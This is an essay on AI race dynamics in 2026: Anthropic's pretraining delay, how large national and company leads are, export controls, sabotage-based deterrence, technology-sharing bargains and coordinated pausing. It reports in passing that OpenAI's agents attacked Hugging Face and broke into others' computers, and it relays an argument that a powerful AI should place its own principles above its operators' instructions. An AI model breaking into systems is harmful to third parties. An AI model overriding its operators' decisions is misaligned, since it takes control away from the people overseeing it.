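On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text and other data. Anthropic wanted more time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision, and that the company would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January.

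Anthropic's promise to use a lead for safety applies only if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor is close. Amodei did not claim such a lead. He called a six-week delay "very substantial" because American rivals are so close, and said the leading American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Anthropic thus accepted a delay that the competitor clauses in its policy don't seem to have required.

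Six weeks could use up almost half of a typical lead over another American company, given the median of 90 days. It would use up between an eighth and a quarter of a 6- to 12-month lead over a Chinese developer.

The delay gave Anthropic time to move staff and improve its security. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that the company had already moved dozens of people from training and running models to security, alignment and monitoring, and was moving well over 100 in total. It also set up restricted computing environments for its most sensitive model weights, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues. Moving so many people may slow its capability work even after the delay ends.

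Anthropic also added a short waiting period to each new model. It will not use a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of future ones for the first 14 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Safety research can start as soon as the company approves the model for internal use. This costs less than 14 days, because researchers can carry on with the previous model. If the new model would make research *k* times as fast as the old one does, the time lost is

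14(1 − 1/*k*) days.

The wait would set Anthropic back 1.3 days if the model sped up research by 10%, 4.7 days if by 50%, and only a week even if it doubled the speed. The setback therefore grows as AI contributes more to its own development, which is also when Anthropic thinks caution matters most. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends for the industry would set a developer back 30 to 45 days if its model doubled the speed of research.

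#### How much the delay really costs

Outsiders cannot easily tell how much time Anthropic is giving up. Smaller research projects continue during the delay, and one commenter under StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had finished pretraining some models and would now spend its computing power on later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another commenter replied that a fake pause would be a serious scandal and that an employee would probably expose it. Neither offered evidence from inside the company.

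A delay also takes less from a developer's lead if rivals have slowed down too. RogerDearnaley pointed out that OpenAI had lost a similar amount of time to safety problems in the autumn. If Anthropic stops for six weeks and its nearest rival has just lost four, Anthropic's lead shrinks by only two. He suspected that Chinese developers were falling behind as well, because American companies had made it harder to distill their models. If so, a larger lead over Chinese developers may partly explain Anthropic's decision to wait, but this is one reader's guess about the company's motives.

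Amodei called the delays costly, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Anthropic's investors didn't seem worried, and its shares, which had been listed on the stock market since 19 November, rose by 15.9% on the day of the announcement. A one-day rise is weak evidence of how many customers the company will lose, though it weakens the idea that investors always punish caution. Anthropic also had its reputation to consider. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, notes that the company was facing growing criticism from the AI safety community, once its closest ally.

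### Whether a lead caused any of this restraint

Developers in a close race gave up days or weeks for safety in 2026. This contradicts the strongest version of the claim that competition rules out time-consuming precautions. But it fits the more careful version, because none of the training pauses with a known end lasted as long as a typical lead, so the developers could probably spare the time.

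Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic had held back its first version of Claude for roughly six months because it wasn't sure that the model was safe. OpenAI launched ChatGPT before Claude came out, so Anthropic lost the chance to release the first product of this kind. Anthropic was then a small company without a product or customers to lose, and a company with large revenues and public shareholders might find the same decision harder. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission, but this is the company's account of its own record.

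Incidents explain the timing of the 2026 pauses better than leads do. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI knew that its agents were more dangerous than it had thought, but its lead hadn't suddenly grown. In Gan's model, a company agrees to a delay if that reduces the risk enough, and an incident can convince a company that it would, even if the company is no further ahead. A company whose systems are breaking into other people's computers also has legal and commercial reasons to stop them, whatever it thinks about the long-term risks.

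The cases can't show whether a larger lead would have produced more restraint, because none of the developers clearly had one. Testing the claim would require comparing developers that were far ahead with developers that weren't, after incidents of similar severity. The seven decisions come from just three companies, and several followed the same wave of incidents. The list also omits unannounced pauses and occasions when a leader considered a pause and decided against it.

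Even a large effect would be hard to detect. If developers paused after 50% of serious incidents when a rival was close and 80% when they were far ahead, researchers would need roughly 40 independent incidents in each situation for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. They would also need to know how far ahead each developer was, or at least how far ahead it thought it was. Anthropic may eventually publish some of this information, since it has to compare itself with its competitors whenever it uses their behavior to justify a high risk, but it can remove confidential details from the public version.

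## Creating a lead on purpose, and the alternatives

A government that wants advanced AI to be safe could try to put a careful developer far ahead of its rivals. This approach assumes that a lead lets a developer take safety measures without falling behind, that policy can create or protect a lead, and that the leader will use it for safety. The first assumption is better supported than the other two, although Fudenberg and Koh found that a larger lead can also make a leader less willing to slow down.

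### The case for an American lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for an American lead in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects superintelligence to bring a military advantage "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons" (quoted in Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap*, 2024), so he thinks it would be too dangerous for the democracies to come second. He also thinks that with a lead of a year or two, they could give up part of it for alignment work at the most dangerous stage, but that a lead of a month or two would be too short for that.

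Anthropic's Dario Amodei makes a similar case. In 2024 he wanted a coalition of democracies to use AI to gain military superiority. ChinaTalk quotes him as writing, after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, that the release made export controls on chips even more important. Anthropic argues in a policy paper on 2028 that democracies already have a substantial lead in computing power and mainly need to avoid wasting it.

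Both men are writing about one country's lead over another. If an American company is seven months ahead of China but only three weeks ahead of an American rival, the national lead gives it hardly any time.

### Ways to create a lead

Export controls slow the follower by making advanced chips harder to buy, and better security does so by preventing it from stealing the leader's weights and methods.

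A merger or a national project creates a lead by removing the nearest rivals. Suppose the leader is American, two other American companies are three months behind it, and the best Chinese developer is seven months behind. If the three American companies merge, the lead grows from three months to seven without anyone making progress. In 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to race to artificial general intelligence. Katzke and Futerman warn that a single heavily guarded project would be easier for an enemy to destroy in one attack, and that its security rules might put off talented researchers.

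### What export controls have achieved

The United States began restricting China's access to advanced AI chips in 2022. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, one motive was the belief that the first country to reach artificial general intelligence would gain irreversible dominance.

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the US now has about nine times as much computing power as China. This doesn't show how much the export controls contributed, because American companies would probably have bought more chips than Chinese ones without them.

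The American lead in months doesn't seem to have grown. Epoch AI found an average of seven months since 2023, and ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives a current lead of six to seven. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, which might let it do research 1.9 times as fast. If so, the Chinese developer would work at about 53% of the American speed and should fall almost six months further behind every year.

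One likely reason this hasn't happened is that Chinese developers benefit from following the leaders. ChinaTalk calls this "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind another rider. Besides distillation and theft, it includes making cheaper versions of the same training data. ChinaTalk estimates that without drafting, China would be 13 to 14 months behind. Another possible reason is that computing power has mattered less to research speed than Parrack's estimate implies.

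Export controls may therefore have kept the lead from shrinking, but there is no good evidence that they have widened it. Their effect could increase as AI does more of the research. ChinaTalk estimates that stopping all drafting, in which followers build on the leader's work, would roughly double the lead. But much of the drafting relies on published ideas, which security can't protect.

### Racing does not move the deadline

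A leader can also try to increase its lead by working faster. This gives it more time at the end of the race, but no more time overall, because the follower's arrival sets the deadline.

Suppose the leader needs 24 months to build a system that would be dangerous without more safety work, and the follower is six months behind and moving at the same speed. The table shows how much time the leader could spend on safety under different policies, calculated from these assumptions.

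| What happens | Leader could finish | Follower finishes | Leader's spare time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their current speed | Month 24 | Month 30 | 6 months |
| Only the leader works a third faster | Month 18 | Month 30 | 12 months |
| Both work a third faster | Month 18 | Month 22.5 | 4.5 months |
| Only the follower works a fifth slower | Month 24 | Month 37.5 | 13.5 months |

If only the leader speeds up, its lead grows by six months, but it reaches the dangerous system six months sooner. This may still be worthwhile, because safety research could be more productive with more capable AI. If the follower speeds up too, both the lead and the total time shrink. Slowing the follower is the only of these policies that gives everybody more time before the dangerous system arrives.

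A follower might speed up because the leader has announced a race. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) think China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, and they want the United States to avoid provoking it. They add that the United States would not be guaranteed to win. Two of them argued for cooperation instead of a race in *Against Racing to AGI* (2025).

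Export controls could also provoke a follower, for instance into building its own chip industry sooner. The advantage in the last row of the table would then be temporary.

### Whether the leader would spend its lead

People want an American lead both for military superiority, which requires keeping the lead, and for time to work on safety, which requires giving some of it up. Amodei wants both, and Kumari (2026) notes in *AI slow down* that he accepts the size of the American lead as a limit on how far the democracies can slow down. President Trump has also stressed the importance of keeping the lead, but as an argument against slowing down at all. A policy that doubled the lead might therefore produce no extra safety work.

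Parrack answers that the United States can use up its lead because its real advantage is in computing power. He estimates that 3.5 times the computing power gives 1.9 times the research speed, which is close to speed growing with the square root of computing power. At that rate, a company that moved half its research computing to safety would keep about 71% of its speed and would still do research 1.3 times as fast as its Chinese counterpart.

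The United States could also use its remaining chips to run AI workers and defend against attacks. If China used half of its computing power for research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much left over as China (8.5 units to 0.5). Parrack adds that a steady pace might cause no delay, since failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release have already set OpenAI back by weeks to months.

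Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* reaches a similar conclusion. It estimates that concrete safety proposals would slow American AI by perhaps 1–2%, while America has a tenfold advantage over China in computing power. The estimate doesn't cover a long pause by one country alone, which most advocates of a pause don't want.

These estimates are rough. Parrack considers what would happen if China pooled its chips in one project while American companies kept theirs separate, or if export controls failed. In the first case, a single American company might no longer have more computing power than the Chinese project.

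How a leader slows down also matters. ChinaTalk expects limits on computing power, or on the use of AI for research, to shrink the American lead without eliminating it. If companies instead keep developing at full speed but delay each model's release by another six months, Chinese developers would wait six months longer to learn from each one, so the real lead might stay the same or grow. Such a delay gives companies time to test each model, but it doesn't slow the growth of their most advanced capabilities.

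A more basic objection is that nobody has shown how much a lead matters. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how a small advantage in models would lead to military domination. Factories, energy, alliances and how quickly a country puts AI to use may matter more. If so, a country loses less by giving up a few months of lead, and has less reason to race for them.

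### Theft, sabotage and war

Katzke and Futerman assume for the sake of argument that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. They ask how other states would behave if they believed this. A nuclear power that expects to lose its ability to retaliate has a reason to attack a rival's superintelligence project before it is finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons.

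They see only three ways to avoid a serious risk of such an attack. The rival might not understand what superintelligence means, but then there would be no need to race against it. The leader might keep its progress secret, which is unlikely for a project that needs so many chips and so much electricity. Or the rival might expect to win, which requires a race too close to leave any time for safety. Under these assumptions, any lead that leaves time for safety also creates a serious risk of attack.

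Better security doesn't solve this problem, because a rival that can't shrink the lead by stealing the leader's work has a stronger reason to use force. In one war game that Katzke and Futerman cite, the states that were behind regularly started direct military conflicts. A war game is weak evidence, since the players don't have to live with the consequences.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose deterring races with the threat of sabotage. A state that tries to dominate through AI can expect its rivals to disrupt the project, first through spying and covert cyberattacks and, if those fail, by attacking its data centers. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They argue that states can already carry out such sabotage, and suggest making it less dangerous by agreeing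 on the steps of escalation and building data centers far from cities.

This kind of deterrence would limit how large a lead could get. An attack that delays the leader uses up its lead just as a pause would, but produces no safety work. Deterrence also depends on rivals noticing in time that someone is close to superintelligence. Unlike missiles, AI is hard to count, and Rendall and colleagues warn that two countries could each think they were stronger and go to war as a result.

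Supporters of a lead can reply that no single system will be decisive. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence. In that case, rivals have less reason to attack, but being first also matters less. Katzke and Futerman accept that the United States can try to stay ahead in technology generally without racing to superintelligence. Their argument therefore applies to a race for one decisive system, and hardly at all to a company a few months ahead with an ordinary product.

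### What a safe winner could do

If the leader finished first, avoided a war and built an AI that did exactly what its operators wanted, those operators would have enormous power. Katzke and Futerman point out that an AI able to defeat foreign armies would also give the few people controlling it an advantage over the rest of their own country, and make a successful coup much more likely. Successful alignment wouldn't prevent this, because an AI that always obeys its operators would obey them during a coup.

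Katzke and Futerman suggest that such a system would have to put moral or constitutional principles above its instructions, as soldiers should when they receive illegal orders. Working out those principles takes time and public debate. A race leaves little of either, because the project has to be fast and secret. A long lead could provide the time, but it wouldn't make the project public.

The same problem exists on a smaller scale when a company sets the speed for its industry. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes the risks worse, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei proposed a slowdown. If every company slowed down equally, the company in front would stay there. That is a good reason to let somebody else set the rules, even if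 Amodei's concerns are sincere.

### Sharing technology in return for restraint

A leader could also offer to share some of its technology if the follower leaves the race. In a preliminary paper, Stafford and Trager modeled this as a bargain between two states, each trying to develop transformative AI, a breakthrough that ends the race.

In every round, each state decides whether to do research, which costs 1. Research may lead to a discovery, but may also cause an accident that harms both states. A state gets the full benefit of a discovery that only it has, and the two states split the benefit of any discovery they both have. Each new discovery at the frontier has a fixed chance of being transformative AI. If it is, the winner receives a benefit in every later round, and the loser suffers a loss.

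Under the deal, the follower does no research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the follower an older one, so the gap stays the same. If either state breaks the deal, both race from then on. If the deal holds, the leader is certain to win, the follower gets new technology without having to develop it, and there are half as many accidents because only one state is experimenting.

#### Why the gap can be too small or too large

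In Stafford and Trager's main example, research leads to a discovery 40% of the time, and one new frontier discovery in ten is transformative AI. The chances of winning shown in the table follow from the model's rules.

| Gap in discoveries | Follower's chance of winning a race | Whether the deal works |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | No, the follower prefers to race |
| 2 | 24% | Yes |
| 3 | 17% | No, the leader prefers to keep its discoveries |

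A follower that is close behind has too good a chance of winning to give it up. If it is far behind, the leader has little to fear and stops sharing. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect.

The follower stays in the race when it is far behind because ordinary discoveries are valuable even to a state that will never win. In the example, catching up by one discovery is worth 0.45 per round forever, or 8.55 in present value. With a 40% chance of success, a round of research is worth 3.42 to the follower, which gives up only 1.25 to do it, including the expected harm to itself from its own accidents. The leader has the opposite interest, because it gains the same 8.55 by keeping a discovery to itself instead of splitting the benefit.

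If ordinary discoveries are worth little enough, the gap between leader and follower has no upper limit. A distant follower either drops out on its own or accepts a deal that the leader is willing to keep.

Higher stakes can make a deal easier to reach. When Stafford and Trager reduced the penalty for losing from 4 to 1 per round, the follower accepted a deal whatever the gap between them, but the leader always refused because it had less to lose from a race.

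Paying the follower to stay out of the race can fail where sharing technology works. The gap grows while the leader pays, until the follower is too far behind to compete and the leader has no reason to keep paying. A follower that expects this won't agree to the deal. Sharing technology keeps the follower close enough to rejoin the race if the leader cheats. Deals can work even when one side can't observe whether the other is complying, for example if transformative AI is many rounds away.

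#### The nuclear precedent

Stafford and Trager compare their bargain to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union first drafted a ban on spreading nuclear weapons. Countries without them objected, and the final version of 1968 promised those countries help with civilian nuclear technology. Some of them could have built a bomb within about a decade, which gave the superpowers a reason to make concessions. About 40 countries can now make nuclear weapons, but only nine have them.

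The treaty may deserve only part of the credit, since some countries also relied on an ally's nuclear weapons for protection. Stafford and Trager also cite evidence that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek nuclear weapons, although one of those studies found that joining the treaty made this less likely.

The comparison is weaker for AI because the same chips and methods can produce an ordinary product or a dangerous system, whereas inspectors can tell a power station from a bomb. Such a bargain also conflicts with export controls, which are meant to widen the gap. If the controls succeed, the leader may no longer have a reason to share. Aschenbrenner proposed offering China a share of the benefits once it was clear that the democracies would win, but in this model China might not believe a promise made that late.

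### Slowing down together

If everyone slows down by the same amount, nobody needs a lead. Alaga and Schuett proposed such a scheme for AI companies in *Coordinated pausing*. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, and one whose model fails stops some of its research and development. The others are told about the failure and stop related work too. They all resume once they have suitable safeguards. This keeps rivals from gaining ground when one company's model fails a test, but the scheme won't work if an important developer refuses to join.

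States may be more willing to cooperate than the usual picture of a race suggests. Katzke and Futerman call the situation a *trust dilemma*, in which each state prefers to hold back if the other does. In their example, each gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (The table in their paper has the 2 and the 0 the wrong way round, which would make holding back the best choice in every case.) A state that sees a chance *q* that the other will hold back should do the same if

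10*q* > 2*q* + (1 − *q*),

or *q* > 1/9, about 11%.

This result depends on superintelligence being dangerous even for the state that builds it. If the payoff for racing alone were 12 instead of 2, each state would race whatever the other did. Governments that disagree about the danger may therefore disagree about what kind of dilemma they face.

Fear of the other side can still cause a race. Katzke and Futerman imagine that the United States sees a 10% risk of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% risk that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If the United States considers the two outcomes equally bad, it will build. If inspections lowered the perceived risk of China building it to below 10%, the United States would choose not to build.

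#### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that the signatories included chief executives and chief scientists. Thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that the number of signatories soon rose to 1,224 and that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

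The letter argues that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow the whole frontier on purpose. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. thezvi points out that it doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports a growing view in the industry that no single company can afford to slow down alone. Several companies stopped some training for days or weeks that year, so this view is too strong for short delays, but it may be true of the longer slowdown discussed in the letter.

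#### Amodei's three steps

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) went further and called for slower progress in AI capabilities. He uses "pacing" more loosely than Fudenberg and Koh do, to mean giving companies enough time to make their models safe and outside evaluators enough time to confirm it. In 2023 he thought a pause made little sense, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. By September 2026 he had changed his mind, partly because AI was speeding up its own development and partly because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face.

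His plan has three steps. Each company would first give outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, as banks sometimes do with regulators. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law prevents this. Finally, democracies would seek agreements with authoritarian states, to the extent that they can verify compliance. When he published the essay, Anthropic unilaterally committed to only the first step. Outside evaluators can show rivals whether a company is keeping its promises, but admitting them doesn't require the company to give up any of its lead.

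Amodei also wants democracies to stay ahead of China. According to The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he supports limits on China's access to chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against theft, and measures against unauthorized distillation.

An agreement among American companies would let each of them use the country's lead over China instead of its own much shorter lead over the next American company. But even that lead may be too short. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk, but he puts the leading American companies at most 6 to 12 months ahead of China. Unless the lead grows, a two-year delay would need China's cooperation. Even if the United States could stop all drafting, the 13 to 14 months ChinaTalk estimates would cover a delay of one year but not two.

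AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* also suggests that starting with domestic regulation may be good, although the group's *AI 2040* scenario begins with an international agreement. A law would bind companies that don't volunteer, and the US could pass it without waiting for China.

### Opposition and government reactions

Trump rejected Amodei's proposal within days and said "whoever wins AI wins". Leavy (2026) agreed with him in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. The objection that slowing down helps China is strongest against a long American slowdown that leaves China free to continue, and much weaker against a delay of a few months. ChinaTalk and Parrack both conclude that the United States could slow down somewhat and stay ahead.

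The Chinese reaction was also hostile. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Global Times, a state newspaper, described the essay as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. This was predictable, since the plan asks China to cooperate while denying it chips. In *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a reader's letter to The Straits Times, Falcucci argues that Amodei's description of China as a grave danger leaves little room for talks. Falcucci would rather start from what both sides stand to lose, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in their nuclear weapons talks.

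The US government had already delayed leading American models before either the letter or the essay appeared. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to postpone the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers after officials found it had similar capabilities. These measures limited who could use the models and did not stop the companies from developing better ones. But they show that a government can delay two close competitors without either having to volunteer to go first.
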